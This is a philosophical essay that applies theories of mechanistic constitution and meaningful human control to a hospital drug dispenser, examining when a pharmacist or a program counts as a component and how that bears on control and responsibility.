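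A backup may also be a standby, which starts only when the main program fails. On a night when the main program works, the standby contributes nothing to what happens to an order, so we shouldn't count it as a component merely because it was available.

Kistler argues that causal betweenness fits only a simple chain and can't account for parts that work in parallel, which most mechanisms have. For example, several of the worm's neurons respond to a harsh touch at the same time. The objection seems right about the experiments but not about betweenness itself, because a process can run along two branches at once, as Craver and colleagues explicitly allow.

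Some philosophers try to identify components without switching anything off. In 1965 J. L. Mackie proposed that a cause is an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition for its effect, or an INUS condition for short. Jens Harbecke applied the idea to mechanisms in 2010, and Couch (2011), in *Mechanisms and constitutive relevance*, used it to separate the relevant parts of a mechanism from the irrelevant ones.

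Suppose a dangerous order arrives and the learned model, the standing rule, the pharmacist and the cabinet all work as they should. Together they are sufficient to hold the dose, but they aren't necessary, because the same set with the rule checker in place of the model would also hold it. The model is insufficient alone, but it isn't redundant within its set, since the other three would let the dose go if the model raised no flag. The model is therefore a component, and so is the rule checker by the same reasoning. The standing rule is also a component, because it is a non-redundant member of both sets.

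This result looks attractive, and Craver and colleagues think the approach may help with backups, though they say it still has to be connected to their analysis of particular cases. One of Kaiser's two objections is that these theories either treat phenomena as capacities, which she thinks is wrong, or apply only to types of mechanism and types of phenomenon. A hospital could learn from a theory about types what holds generally consist of, but not what happened to one order on one night.

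Her other objection is that the approach doesn't exclude mere correlates, such as the alert log. In normal running, the log has an entry only if the system has referred the order. Whenever there is an entry and the pharmacist and cabinet are working properly, a hold follows. The entry is therefore part of a sufficient condition, and it is non-redundant because a working pharmacist and cabinet are not sufficient for a hold without it. By this standard the log is a component, even though deleting an entry has no effect. To exclude it, we have to ask what would happen if someone interfered with the entry, which means returning to the experiments. The electricity supply is also part of every sufficient condition, so the approach doesn't solve the problem of gravity and oxygen either.

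### No De-Coupling

Baumgartner and Casini's own theory does exclude some candidates from the mechanism. Their 2017 paper, *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*, turned the impossibility objection into a definition. Components are distinguished by the fact that no one can change the whole without changing some part of it. Any way of changing the phenomenon also changes at least one of its components, by a separate causal route.

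Something is a component if and only if it belongs to a set of parts that meets four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires of the set |
|---|---|
| Parthood | Whatever the members of the set do takes place within the space and time that the phenomenon occupies |
| Coupling | Every cause of the phenomenon that we are considering is also a cause of what at least one member does |
| Minimality | If we drop any member, Coupling no longer holds |
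| No De-Coupling | Coupling still holds however many further causes of the phenomenon we bring in |

Baumgartner and Casini hold that constitution best explains why researchers never find a cause that affects the phenomenon without affecting any of its parts. They conclude that constitution is a relation of its own, not a kind of causation. No single experiment can establish it, and ruling out a part also takes a long search, because a part that doesn't fit one set of parts might still belong to another. The theory therefore defines a component clearly, but researchers can identify components only gradually.

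Under No De-Coupling, both kidneys are components of the mechanism that regulates the blood's concentration, because each belongs to some minimal set, though perhaps not the same one. The bicycle's bottom bracket is not a component, because it has no causes in common with the movement. By analogy, we expect the dispenser's two programs to be components and the standing rule not to be.

The case for excluding the bracket is less secure than it looks. Baumgartner and Casini exclude it because the bracket and the movement are independent of each other, but they had argued earlier that the bracket influences the movement. Rust in the bracket slows the bicycle, so it is a common cause of both. The bracket stays out only if every such cause also affects some other member of the set, in which case the bracket is superfluous and Minimality excludes it. This is plausible, since rust that slows the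 bicycle also slows the spindle. Likewise, a manager who suspends the standing rule also stops the pharmacist from getting flagged orders and pressing hold, so the set doesn't need the rule if it includes the pharmacist.

The same reasoning applies to the two programs. If we count indirect causes, whatever makes a program flag a safe order also leads the pharmacist to press hold, so the programs are as superfluous as the rule once the pharmacist is in the set. Likewise, everything that makes the cabinet withhold a dose also affects the latch that keeps the dose in, so the latch alone might satisfy Coupling, and Minimality would then exclude everything before it. The two kidneys avoid this problem because they work side by side, not in sequence. Krickel makes a related complaint that theories of this kind represent a phenomenon by a single variable and so can't adequately represent mechanisms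 that unfold over time.

We can recover a sensible verdict by treating a single stage as the phenomenon, such as the screening of an order, which ends with or without a flag. An engineer can produce a flag by acting on either the rule checker or the learned model alone, so a set containing only one of them fails Coupling. The set containing both satisfies it, and we can't drop either, so both programs are components of the screening. But this works only if someone has already divided the process into stages.

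Parthood is the other difficulty for a system whose parts are in different places. Baumgartner and Casini use a deliberately thin notion, on which one thing is part of another if the region of space and time it occupies lies inside the other's. They say that mechanists take such relations for granted. Taking them for granted is reasonable for a kidney, but for the dispenser it brings back the trouble with the 2007 parthood condition, because the result depends on whether we say that the release occupies the cabinet, the ward or every place where something relevant happens. It is even less clear what region the standing rule occupies, since it exists in a handbook, in a line of the software's settings and in what the staff believe they should do.

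Kaiser objects to any requirement that components lie inside the acting object, because many mechanisms cross the boundaries of the bodies they belong to. Kistler also uses spatial inclusion as a criterion, but he leaves open whether his account extends beyond biology. He notes that if an epidemic is a mechanism, its parts may be far apart in space and time, and the criterion would have to change. A hospital with remote software raises the same question on a smaller scale. No De-Coupling has the clearest rule for excluding parts, but we can't apply it to such a hospital until we have drawn a boundary by some other method.

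### Operators who did nothing

On the night of the harmful release, the pharmacist read the flag and let the order through. If she had been away from her desk, the flag would have gone unread and the dose would still have gone out. The cabinet might also have had an emergency override that never fired. In each case, people will ask whether a person or component that didn't intervene was part of the mechanism behind the release.

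Kaiser gives a partial answer. An entity can be a component only if it takes part in some activity at least once during the process. The calcium store in a muscle fibre belongs to the mechanism of contraction, although it releases its calcium only when a signal arrives. The entity's role may also be passive, like that of a pump to which another molecule binds. But an ability that the entity doesn't use is not a component, so the mechanism includes the store's release of calcium but not its mere capacity to release it.

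By this standard, the pharmacist who read the flag is a possible component and the absent pharmacist isn't. An override can also be a possible component if it ran but never fired. One that compares every dose with a limit has done something even if it finds nothing wrong, just as the rule checker did when it examined the harmful order and raised no flag. An override that waits for a signal the nurse never sends has done nothing, so its unused ability to stop the dose doesn't make it a component, even if the ward felt safer because of it.

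Craver and colleagues demand that any good account allow for prevention, which is a reason for the opposite view. Prevention is easy to handle when the pharmacist presses hold and the cabinet keeps the dose, because we can test both events. When she doesn't press the button, nothing passes from her to the cabinet. Her inaction still contributed to the release if making a difference is enough, since the cabinet would have kept the dose if she had pressed hold, but not if contributing requires a physical process. Craver and colleagues leave open which of these is right.

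We can still run the tests on an omission. Suppose the process ends when the dose leaves the cabinet, and the part under test is the fact that nobody presses hold. If we have someone press hold, the cabinet keeps the dose, so the omission passes the inhibition test. For the activation test, we compare the ward with and without an order in the queue. If the pharmacist is away, nobody presses hold in either case, so the omission fails. The standing rule gave the same results, so an absent pharmacist also belongs on the list of conditions, next to the rota.

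The pharmacist who read the flag and let the order through is harder to classify. The flag affected her, because without it she would not have looked at the order. But the cabinet would have released the dose even if she had never looked. Only a decision to hold the order would have changed the outcome, and the flag didn't lead her to hold it. Her position is like that of testosterone in the finasteride example, where the drug has an effect, but not the effect that would make hair grow. On the process reading of betweenness, she was not between this order and its release, which is odd because she was the only person who made a decision about it.

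The odd result comes from describing release as the only way the process can end. If we ask instead what happens to a flagged order, the process can end with a release or a hold. Different orders lead the pharmacist to different decisions, and her decisions lead to different outcomes, so she lies between the order and the outcome. This description also fits the idea of a phenomenon as a relation between inputs and outputs. But it doesn't guarantee her a place in the mechanism, because if she releases every order whatever it contains, the order makes no difference to her decision, and she isn't between on this description either.

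An account that includes omissions has to avoid including too many of them. The hospital's director could also have stopped the dose in some way, and a visitor standing next to the cabinet could have pulled out its plug, but neither did. The pharmacist differs from them partly because the standing rule gives her the task, which is a fact about what she ought to do and so bears on responsibility. The machinery also sets her apart, because the system sends the flag to her screen and the cabinet responds to her hold button. An engineer can check both of these facts without knowing anyone's job description.

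These two facts may be missing even where many people could in principle have intervened. If someone at OpenAI could have halted the run that led to the Medicare breach but received no signal that anything was wrong, they were in much the same position as the director, who could have stopped the dose but never saw the flag.

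## Testing people as parts of a system

The dispenser's pharmacist is easy to test because an equation determines what she does. Real people are harder to test because they read, hesitate and notice when somebody is experimenting on them. Philosophers of mind faced part of this problem in a dispute about whether a person's thinking can take place partly outside the brain. Defenders of extended cognition say that it can, for instance in bodily movements or the use of a notebook. Their opponents reply that these things only supply the brain with inputs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rely on the defenders' view, so the dispute is the nearest precedent for applying Craver's test to people who work with software.

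### Eyes, notebooks and headsets

Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, brought Craver's test into this dispute. Each side had relied on a definition of thinking that the other rejected, and the test doesn't need such a definition.

Kaplan also argues that the strength of a connection is the wrong test of whether something belongs to a mechanism. The philosopher John Haugeland had proposed that two things are separate parts only if little information passes between them, and concluded that brain, body and surroundings form one system. But a toaster depends entirely on its electricity supply, and the generator is still not part of the toasting mechanism. In a hospital, the volume of data passing between a program and a person is likewise weak evidence that the person belongs to the mechanism, since the alert log may receive far more data than the pharmacist does.

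Kaplan's main real example is an experiment that Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz published in 1995. A screen showed participants a pattern of coloured blocks, a store of loose blocks and an empty workspace. They used a mouse to rebuild the pattern as quickly and accurately as they could, while the experimenters tracked their eyes. If they had made full use of memory, they would have needed to look at the pattern only about four times. They often looked at it before picking up a block and again before putting it down, apparently to get the colour first and the position later. When the experimenters made them keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, they could still do the task but took about three times as long. Kaplan concludes that the eye movements are a component of the mechanism behind the copying, because the task changed them and preventing them changed the performance.

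In *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion* (2022), Gillett, Whyte and colleagues redescribe this experiment in terms of the 2021 test. The start condition is the instructions, the arrangement of blocks and the signal to begin, and the end condition is how well the participant does. On this description nobody intervenes on the copying as a whole, so the impossibility objection doesn't arise. Michael Baumgartner and Wendy Wilutzky had argued in 2017 that this objection undermined the entire dispute. Gillett and colleagues take no side on whether cognition is extended and claim only that the test can help to decide particular cases.

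The block-copying experiments include only two of the three that the 2021 test requires. The task activated the eye movements, and fixing the gaze inhibited them. Nobody tested whether moving a participant's eyes in the usual way would make them copy, and it is hard to see why it would. The startled rabbit's heart also passes the activation and inhibition tests, so the case for the eye movements needs more evidence. The best candidate is the close match between where people looked and which fact about a block they needed next. The rabbit's heartbeat does not match the details of its behavior in this way.

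Kaplan's other cases rest on weaker evidence. One is the bluefin tuna, which can swim about seven times faster than estimates of its muscle power predict, apparently because it exploits currents and the swirls of water that its own tail makes. Kaplan expects these swirls to pass the test, since swimming produces them and they affect the swimming. A ship's wake would fail, because the tuna's swimming can't change it.

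Gillett and colleagues add laboratory results on other fish. Drucker and Lauder found that black surfperch shed rings of water that push them forwards, while bluegill sunfish mostly shed rings sideways, which gives them little thrust. Liao and colleagues put fish into water with swirls they had made themselves, and found that the fish used less muscle to keep swimming steadily. Gillett and colleagues accept this as the bottom-up experiment, while admitting that it differs slightly in form. The difference seems to matter more than they allow, since matching is meant to catch such gaps. The fish made the swirls in the activation experiments, but the apparatus made them in this one, and Liao and colleagues measured muscular effort although the phenomenon was supposed to be speed.

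Kaplan uses the test to exclude the climbing surface from the mechanism by which a gecko sticks to it. Raising the surface's energy makes the gecko stick more strongly, but gripping doesn't alter the surface, so he classes the surface as a background condition. Kaiser, however, counts part of the gecko's surroundings as belonging to the mechanism. Kaplan also says that failing the test doesn't show that something is not a component, so he needs a further argument to exclude the surface.

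Kaplan's last case is Otto, a fictional man with a memory disorder who finds his way around Manhattan by consulting a notebook. Changing the address in the notebook would send Otto to the wrong street, and using the notebook would lead him to rewrite parts of it. Kaplan calls this result provisional because it comes from a thought experiment.

Smart (2022), in *Minds in the Metaverse*, discusses a case closer to a system of people and software. He starts from Foldit, a real program in which users help to predict how a protein folds by adjusting its shape on a screen. Automatic routines search for better shapes, while users limit what the routines may change and sometimes persist with a shape that a fully automatic search would discard. The program also marks parts of the molecule that need the users' attention. Smart then imagines a version for the HoloLens, a headset that displays three-dimensional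 images in the room around the wearer. He argues that the wearer, the headset, the images and the online routines form one mechanism that makes the prediction, and that the resulting thought process still belongs to the wearer.

According to Baumgartner and Casini, Smart takes the 2021 test to establish that the headset and its images are components. But the application doesn't exist, so the result is at most a prediction. Foldit would be a better first case, because its engineers could run the same search with and without a user's restrictions and compare the resulting shapes.

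### A test that is too easy to pass

Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, objects that the block-copying experiment would equally show that thinking extends into the arms, a conclusion nobody draws. Participants moved their arms as well as their eyes. Holding their arms still would have spoiled the copying, and a different pattern would have produced different arm movements, so the arms pass the test just as the eyes do.

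Hewitson, Kaplan and Sutton suggest looking at how specific a part's influence is. Stopping the heart ends all performance, but no change to the heartbeat would make a participant put a red block in place of a blue one. Krickel replies that arms do have this kind of influence, since nudging the arm just before the participant lets go of a block would leave a slightly different pattern. She thinks the arm movements are components of the copying but have nothing to do with working memory, the ability the experimenters were using the copying to study.

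Krickel therefore counts a component as part of the ability itself only if it is a component under every way of testing that ability. Arm movements don't meet this condition, because participants could still remember and copy by telling a computer where each block should go. Krickel leaves open whether eye movements meet it, because nobody knows whether blindfolded people could do a version of the task by touch. Gillett and colleagues call it plausible that they do. Krickel's best candidate is gesturing while solving spatial problems. People gesture more when a problem gets harder, and they succeed less when they are not allowed to gesture.

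The same distinction applies to the pharmacist. Her finger on the button is part of the explanation of how one dose left the cabinet on one night. But if the hospital wants to know what human checking contributes in general, the button is like the arm, since she could have registered the same decision by telephone or on paper. The hospital would have to vary how she receives orders and reports her decisions, and see what is always needed to stop dangerous orders. Krickel points out that it is much easier to show that a part fails her condition than to show that it meets it. A part fails if one version of the task works without it, but showing that it is always needed takes an experiment for every version.

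### Obeying and judging

When we ran the tests on the equations, P stood for pressing hold, whatever the pharmacist's reason. With a real pharmacist, the reason matters. Suppose an experimenter tells her to press hold on a safe order, and the cabinet withholds the dose. On another occasion she presses hold because she has read the patient's notes and thinks the dose too high. She makes the same movement both times, but only the second press involves her judgment about the dose. The mismatch is like the one between the worm neuron's bursts and its continuous firing. Instructing her to press hold shows that the button is connected to the cabinet, which an engineer could have found out without her.

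Kaplan describes an experiment that shows what a better match looks like. Romo and colleagues trained monkeys to compare two vibrations on the skin of the hand and report which was faster. They then replaced one vibration with electrical stimulation of the brain cells that normally fire in time with it, and the monkeys performed as well as before. The artificial activity was similar enough to the natural activity to replace it in the task.

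An experimenter cannot stimulate a judgement in this way but can change what the pharmacist has to judge. In an exercise with an invented patient, the experimenter could leave the order unchanged, so that both programs process the same input as before, and add an allergy to notes that only the pharmacist reads. If she now withholds the dose, she does so by reading and judging. Because the note can affect the cabinet only through her, the intervention is also close to ideal in Woodward's sense.

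Inhibition raises the same difficulty, because a pharmacist who is away from her desk differs from one who is there and can't judge.

| What the experimenter does | What the pharmacist then does | What a changed outcome would show |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her to press hold on a chosen order | Follows an instruction | The button controls the cabinet |
| Calls her away from her desk | Nothing | It matters whether someone is at the desk |
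| Hides the patient's notes from her | Decides with less information | The notes matter to her decisions |
| Adds an allergy to notes that only she reads | Reads and judges | Her judgement can change the release |

Matching also requires the amounts to overlap, and for people the most obvious amount is time. If the pharmacist has five minutes for each flag in an exercise but had twenty seconds on the night of the harmful release, a good performance in the exercise is weak evidence about that night. Investigators can record how long an order stayed on her screen and whether she opened the notes. These are imperfect signs, since someone can look at a page without taking it in.

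We can make "the same kind of activity" more precise by asking which facts her decisions depend on. The experimenter prepares pairs of orders that differ in one relevant fact, such as the patient's weight, and checks whether she treats the two differently. If her decisions depend on the same facts in the exercise and on the ward, it is reasonable to call the activity the same. This proposal covers only one sort of case, and it requires ward orders that happen to form similar pairs.

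### People who notice and compensate

When we switched off a part in the equations, we assumed that the others would go on responding as before. The rule checker does, because its code doesn't depend on whether the learned model is running. But if flags stop arriving, the pharmacist may suspect a fault and start reading the whole queue. In design A, where she can stop any order, the cabinet might then withhold as many dangerous doses as before.

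The experiment changed the pharmacist's behaviour as well as the model's, and the two changes cancelled out, so an investigator who recorded only the doses would wrongly conclude that the learned model made no difference. One kidney similarly takes over when the other is gone, but the pharmacist takes over because she noticed something. Announcing that the model will be off also leads her to take over, without her having to notice anything. The announcement makes the intervention fat-handed, in Woodward's terms, because it affects the outcome through her as well as through the missing flags.

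A pharmacist who learns that the hospital has installed a second program may also read each order less carefully. The program's measured effect might then be much smaller in its second year than in its first week, when the pharmacist was still reading carefully.

Investigators can reduce the problem by randomizing whether the model's flag appears on each order, so that a long stretch without flags doesn't alert the pharmacist to the experiment. They should also record what she does, since a rise in the number of orders she opens would reveal that she is compensating. Her extra vigilance is part of the answer if the question is how the ward would cope without the model, but it has to be excluded if the question is what the model did on an ordinary night.

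Hiding a flag from the pharmacist on a live ward for the sake of an experiment may let a dangerous dose reach a patient, and no hospital should agree to it. Researchers therefore usually have to run the inhibition test somewhere else or reconstruct it from records.

### Simulators, replayed logs and natural variation

A simulator is a working copy of the system with invented patients and an empty medicine cabinet. Investigators can run every experiment in it, including the dangerous ones, as often as they like. The results carry over well to the real programs if the copy uses the same code, settings and kinds of order. The pharmacist's results show what she can do, but not necessarily what she does on the ward. She knows that nobody will be hurt, and she probably expects dangerous orders because it is an exercise. Making dangerous orders as rare as they are on the ward would help, but the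 exercise would have to run much longer for her to see enough of them.

Replaying logs avoids some of this artificiality. Investigators run last year's real orders through the software with one part removed and compare the flags. Suppose the learned model flagged 200 of 10,000 orders, and the rule checker flagged 150 of those. Without the model, the other 50 would not have gone to the pharmacist. If she held 10 of those 50, those 10 doses would have gone out under design B, where she can stop only referred orders.

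This works only when an order loses its flag, because we know that an order without a flag is released. If an order gains a flag, for example when the investigators replay the log with a lower threshold, we don't know what the pharmacist would have decided, since the log has no decision from her on that order. Under design A, even the effect of removing a flag is uncertain, because she might have found the order herself. One replay also isn't enough if the learned model's scores vary slightly between runs.

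We can treat removing the pharmacist in the same way. If she held 12 orders last year and nobody else would have stopped them, those 12 doses would have gone out without her. The count doesn't show whether she held them because they were dangerous. To find that out, investigators have to compare them with the orders she let through.

Natural variation consists of changes that happened without any experimenter, such as a night with no pharmacist on duty, a software failure or a new threshold. It involves the real ward, real patients and a pharmacist who wasn't taking part in a study. But these changes rarely happen one at a time. Nights without a pharmacist may also have fewer doctors and sicker patients, and a failure that disables the learned model may slow the cabinet too. If outcomes get worse, we can't be sure which change was responsible.

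A threshold offers a cleaner comparison. If the learned model flags orders that score 50 or more, then orders that score 49 and 50 are probably about equally dangerous, but only the second goes to the pharmacist. If doses just below the threshold go out much more often than doses just above it, the referral and her review explain most of the difference. This result holds for borderline orders but may not hold for extreme overdoses, since none score just below the threshold for comparison.

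Hospitals can also run a controlled experiment on live orders by having a second pharmacist read a random sample of them before the dose leaves the cabinet. No patient would lose a check, though some would wait longer for their medicine. The experiment would measure the effect of adding a second reviewer, which may be much smaller than the effect of having one reviewer instead of none, so it can't replace a test that removes the only reviewer.

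### When nothing changes

Many of these experiments will show no difference. Suppose investigators remove the pharmacist's review from 300 simulated orders and the outcome is the same every time. Her review may still matter, because they could easily have missed a small effect. If review changes the outcome of one order in a hundred, the chance of seeing no change in 300 independent trials is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent.

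To find the largest rate that remains reasonably compatible with seeing no changes in n trials, we look for the rate p at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The solution is the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval. For small p, it is close to 3/n.

| Trials without any change | Highest rate still compatible (95 per cent bound) |
|---|---|
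| 30 | 9.5 per cent |
| 300 | 1.0 per cent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent |

Whether 1 per cent is negligible depends on the number of orders. In a hospital group that refers 50,000 orders a year, it would mean up to 500 different outcomes.

The calculation also counts only trials in which the part had a chance to matter. If 285 of the 300 orders were safe and any pharmacist would have let them through, only 15 trials test whether she stops dangerous ones, and the bound rises to about 18 per cent. Ten pharmacists who each handle 30 orders make 300 decisions, but they are still a sample of only ten people. If none of them ever stops a dose, as many as 26 per cent of pharmacists in the wider profession could still be people who sometimes would.

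A positive result also needs care, because a person may decide differently about the same order on Monday and on Thursday with nothing else changed. With a program that always gives the same output for the same input, one changed outcome in a replay is enough to show that the part made a difference. With a person, investigators have to show some orders twice under identical conditions to learn how often the person's decision changes anyway, and then check whether the experiment changes it more often than that.

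### How much a person contributes

Two pharmacists can both be on a list of a mechanism's components and contribute very different amounts, because the list records only whether each one belongs. Causal mediation analysis, which Craver and colleagues connect with their own test, measures the difference in their contributions.

In one version of the dispenser, the pharmacist reviews every order and the cabinet also has an automatic lock, and either can keep the dose in. The lock stops 60 per cent of dangerous orders and no safe ones. The pharmacist presses hold on 70 per cent of dangerous orders and 5 per cent of safe ones. Within each group, her decisions are independent of the lock's.

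A dangerous order gets through only if both miss it, which happens in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 per cent of cases. The cabinet therefore withholds 88 per cent of dangerous doses and 5 per cent of safe ones, so the total effect of danger on withholding is 88 − 5 = 83 percentage points.

To isolate the pharmacist's part of the effect, we imagine that the lock treats a dangerous order as safe while she responds to it as dangerous. The cabinet would then withhold 70 per cent of such orders instead of 5, so the effect through her alone is 65 points. If instead the lock worked normally and she responded to dangerous orders as she does to safe ones, the cabinet would withhold 1 − 0.4 × 0.95 = 62 per cent, which is 26 points fewer than the 88 per cent it withholds when both respond normally. The two figures differ because she and the lock catch many of the same orders.

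| Pharmacist | Holds, dangerous orders | Holds, safe orders | Total effect of danger | Through her route alone | Lost if she stopped responding to danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70% | 5% | 83 points | 65 points | 26 points |
| Hasty | 10% | 5% | 59 points | 5 points | 2 points |
| Holds everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |

Both the careful and the hasty pharmacist are more likely to press hold when an order is dangerous. Pressing hold stops the dose from being released, so both pharmacists lie between the order and its outcome. Only the measure shows that the hasty pharmacist has very little effect. A pharmacist who holds every order determines every outcome, but the danger of an order has no effect through her because she holds safe orders too.

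These figures depend on the system a person works in. If the hospital buys a lock that stops 95 per cent of dangerous orders, the loss from removing the careful pharmacist's response falls from 26 points to about 3, although she works as before. The smaller number does not mean that she is less diligent, and it does not measure her share of the blame when a dose does harm.

Estimating the figures from records also requires the strong assumption that nothing unmeasured affects both the pharmacist's decision and the outcome. A nurse who distrusts an order might phone the pharmacist and also switch the cabinet off by hand, and we would then credit the pharmacist with stopping doses that the nurse had stopped. Randomly assigning the pharmacist's decisions would remove the problem, but a pharmacist who carries out an assigned decision is no longer judging the order.

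## From the list of parts to control and responsibility

A hospital may know from its tests which people and programs took part in handling an order. It still has to find out whether those people controlled the dispenser and whether any of them is responsible for a harmful dose. A pharmacist can take part in every hold the dispenser makes without helping to detect any danger that the software would have missed.

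### A hundred dangerous orders

In one month, doctors send the dispenser 100 dangerous orders. In 80 of them, the danger is a drug interaction on the software's list. In the other 20, it appears only in the free-text notes, where a nurse may have typed that the patient once collapsed after taking a similar drug. The software doesn't read these notes, so it flags the 80 and misses the 20.

In design A the pharmacist can hold any order, and we suppose she reads every one along with the notes. She holds the 80 flagged orders and catches 15 of the other 20, so the cabinet withholds 95 doses. In design B she sees only the flagged orders and holds all 80, so the other 20 doses go out. If nobody presses hold, the cabinet withholds nothing in either design.

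Removing the pharmacist altogether shows how much depends on the button. We can find out how much depends on her judgement by replacing her with a relay, a switch that presses hold whenever a flag arrives.

| | Pharmacist at work | Relay in her place | Nobody presses hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 95 withheld | 80 withheld | 0 withheld |
| Design B | 80 withheld | 80 withheld | 0 withheld |

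In design B the pharmacist is necessary for every hold, but the relay would do as well in her place, so for these 100 orders she doesn't make the system more responsive to reasons for withholding a dose. In design A, replacing her with the relay would lose the 15 holds that came from reading the notes. Removing either the pharmacist or the software from design B would lose all 80 holds, so we can't divide the credit between them by counting the holds lost when each is removed.

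She may still respond to reasons for releasing a dose. Suppose the software also flags 40 safe orders that month, and she recognises 30 of them as false alarms. The relay would withhold needed medicine from all 40 patients, while she withholds it from only 10. Missing a needed dose can be serious, so an assessment that counted only dangerous orders would undervalue her.

Besides its lower score, Design B has another fault. As we saw with Brown and his drug, Fischer and Ravizza require the reasons that a mechanism recognises to form an understandable pattern. Design B withholds a drug if its danger is on the list but releases it if an equal danger is in the notes. An engineer would understand why the software does this, but it makes little sense as a pattern of reasons, because where somebody typed a warning has no bearing on how dangerous the dose is.

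The mechanism behind the harmful releases also has different parts in the two designs. In design B the 20 unflagged orders never reach the pharmacist, so she isn't part of the mechanism behind any of those releases. In design A she reads all 20 and lets 5 through, so she is part of the mechanism behind those 5. If an inquiry blamed everyone on the list of parts, it would blame the pharmacist in design A, which is safer, and clear her in design B, which is more dangerous.

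### Parts who are not responsible

Being part of the mechanism is therefore not enough to make someone responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about people "in the loop", who have some role while the system runs. Such people may be able to influence some parts of a process but not the parts that matter most morally. Some have too little information or too few options, for instance if their whole job is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. Others can't respond well under the circumstances, or don't know what the system can do. In design B, the pharmacist can influence the orders the software has already caught, but not the ones it has missed.

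Information matters even for the flagged orders. Veluwenkamp (2022) considers a system that recommends an action, which a person then accepts or rejects. If the system gives her too little information to tell whether the recommendation is correct, she may not know when to intervene, and we can't appropriately hold her responsible for her choice. A pharmacist whose screen shows only the word "flagged" would be in this position, even though she would pass the same tests as a colleague who sees the full record.

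An example in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) separates the question of who takes part in an action from the question of who is responsible for it. An adult and a small child rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would step in if necessary. The child is at least as much a part of the robbery as the adult, but we hold the adult responsible, because only the adult is a fully responsible moral agent. Likewise, the learned model is clearly a component of the mechanism behind a hold, but nobody would blame it for a missed danger in the way we blame a person.

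The list comes closer to settling some legal questions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some kinds of liability require only a fairly simple form of causal control, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Showing that someone's action lay between an order and a release would be strong evidence of causal control, but it would leave open whether she knew the dose was dangerous or had time to find out.

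### Responsible people who are not parts

A person can also be responsible without being part of the mechanism. The manager chose design B over design A before any of the 100 orders arrived, and no order affected the choice. The choice is a standing condition of each release, and by the count above, design B released 15 dangerous doses that design A would have stopped. If the manager knew that the software didn't read the notes and that others could fairly hold a manager to account for the result, the manager satisfies the tracing condition.

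Tracing often assigns responsibility on the basis of an earlier choice. In the usual example, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven repeat, a drunk driver causes an accident. At the moment of the crash she is too incapacitated to meet the ordinary conditions for responsibility, but she is responsible for having drunk while knowing that she would drive. If somebody had secretly drugged her tea, responsibility would trace back to that person.

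Tracing differs from running the same test over a longer period because it depends on what people understood. If we started the process earlier, say at the hospital's decision to buy a dispenser, the manager would be a component, but so would the electrician who installed the cabinet and the clerk who typed the contract. Suppose two engineers each wrote half of the flagging code, and the supplier told only one of them that some hospitals record drug reactions in free text. Their work is equally necessary for every flag, but the informed engineer bears more responsibility.

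Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe duties that come before any accident. Building on earlier work by van den Hoven, they hold that people who operate a system have to check whether it allows them to do what they ought to do, and that designers have to build it so that this check isn't unduly difficult. A pharmacist who starts a job in design B ought to ask which dangers will never appear on her screen. If she asks and the supplier's manual implies that the software reads the whole record, she has done her part, and responsibility may go back to the supplier.

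This understanding can be hard to gain. Mark Roorda has argued that autonomous weapons could remain under sufficient control with no operator involved in the attack, if commanders follow proper targeting procedures beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't require anyone to be close to the action in space or time, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. They cite a list by the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon of what a general would have to weigh before using such a weapon, including the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular battle, whether staff could switch it off at once and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A hospital manager has an easier task, but a signed purchase form doesn't prove that the manager has done it.

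### Whose reasons the system answers to

The people whose reasons a system tracks need not be among its parts either. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, rank reasons by how close they are to an action, using the example of cars that can be driven manually or automatically. A car may steer right because the driver intends to leave the motorway, and she may also want to get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. Closer reasons tend to be simpler and nearer to the action in time, and more distant ones underlie them.

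On a ward, the distant reasons often belong to other people. A committee may have set the maximum doses in the rule checker years ago, after weighing the risk of an overdose against the risk of leaving patients in pain. When the rule checker flags an order, it responds to the committee's reasons, even though no member is in the building. A component may also have reasons that the system should ignore. The pharmacist may want to finish her shift early, but the dispenser would be worse if it released doses faster for that reason. So the list of parts can't show whose reasons the system should respond to.

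Veluwenkamp argues that the debate has also been unclear about what a reason is. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is whatever moves a person to act, which on an influential view is a belief together with a desire. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain has a motivating reason, but if it isn't going to rain, she has no normative reason to take it. Veluwenkamp finds that writers on meaningful human control, including Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, mostly describe tracking in terms of intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. He argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons. Theories of individual responsibility, which give the account much of its plausibility, need normative reasons to explain why manipulation excuses people. Manipulated people still act on their beliefs and desires,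 but they fail to recognise and act on the good reasons that exist.

How we score the 20 unflagged orders depends on which reading we choose. Suppose everybody on the ward believes that an order without a flag is safe. When the cabinet releases one, it does what the staff want, so if tracking concerned motivating reasons, design B would succeed on all 20. But the patient's earlier collapse is a fact that counts against giving the drug, and design B doesn't respond to it. On Veluwenkamp's reading design B therefore fails on these orders, which is the verdict a hospital should want.

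The normative reading fits less easily with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's verdict that a weapon tracks the reasons of a commander who knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack. If only good reasons counted, the weapon would fail the tracking condition, and the commander would seem to have lost control of it. A defender of the normative reading could say that the military advantage is a real reason for the attack, although far weightier reasons count against it. The weapon would then track one normative reason and ignore others, and roughly the same is true of design B.

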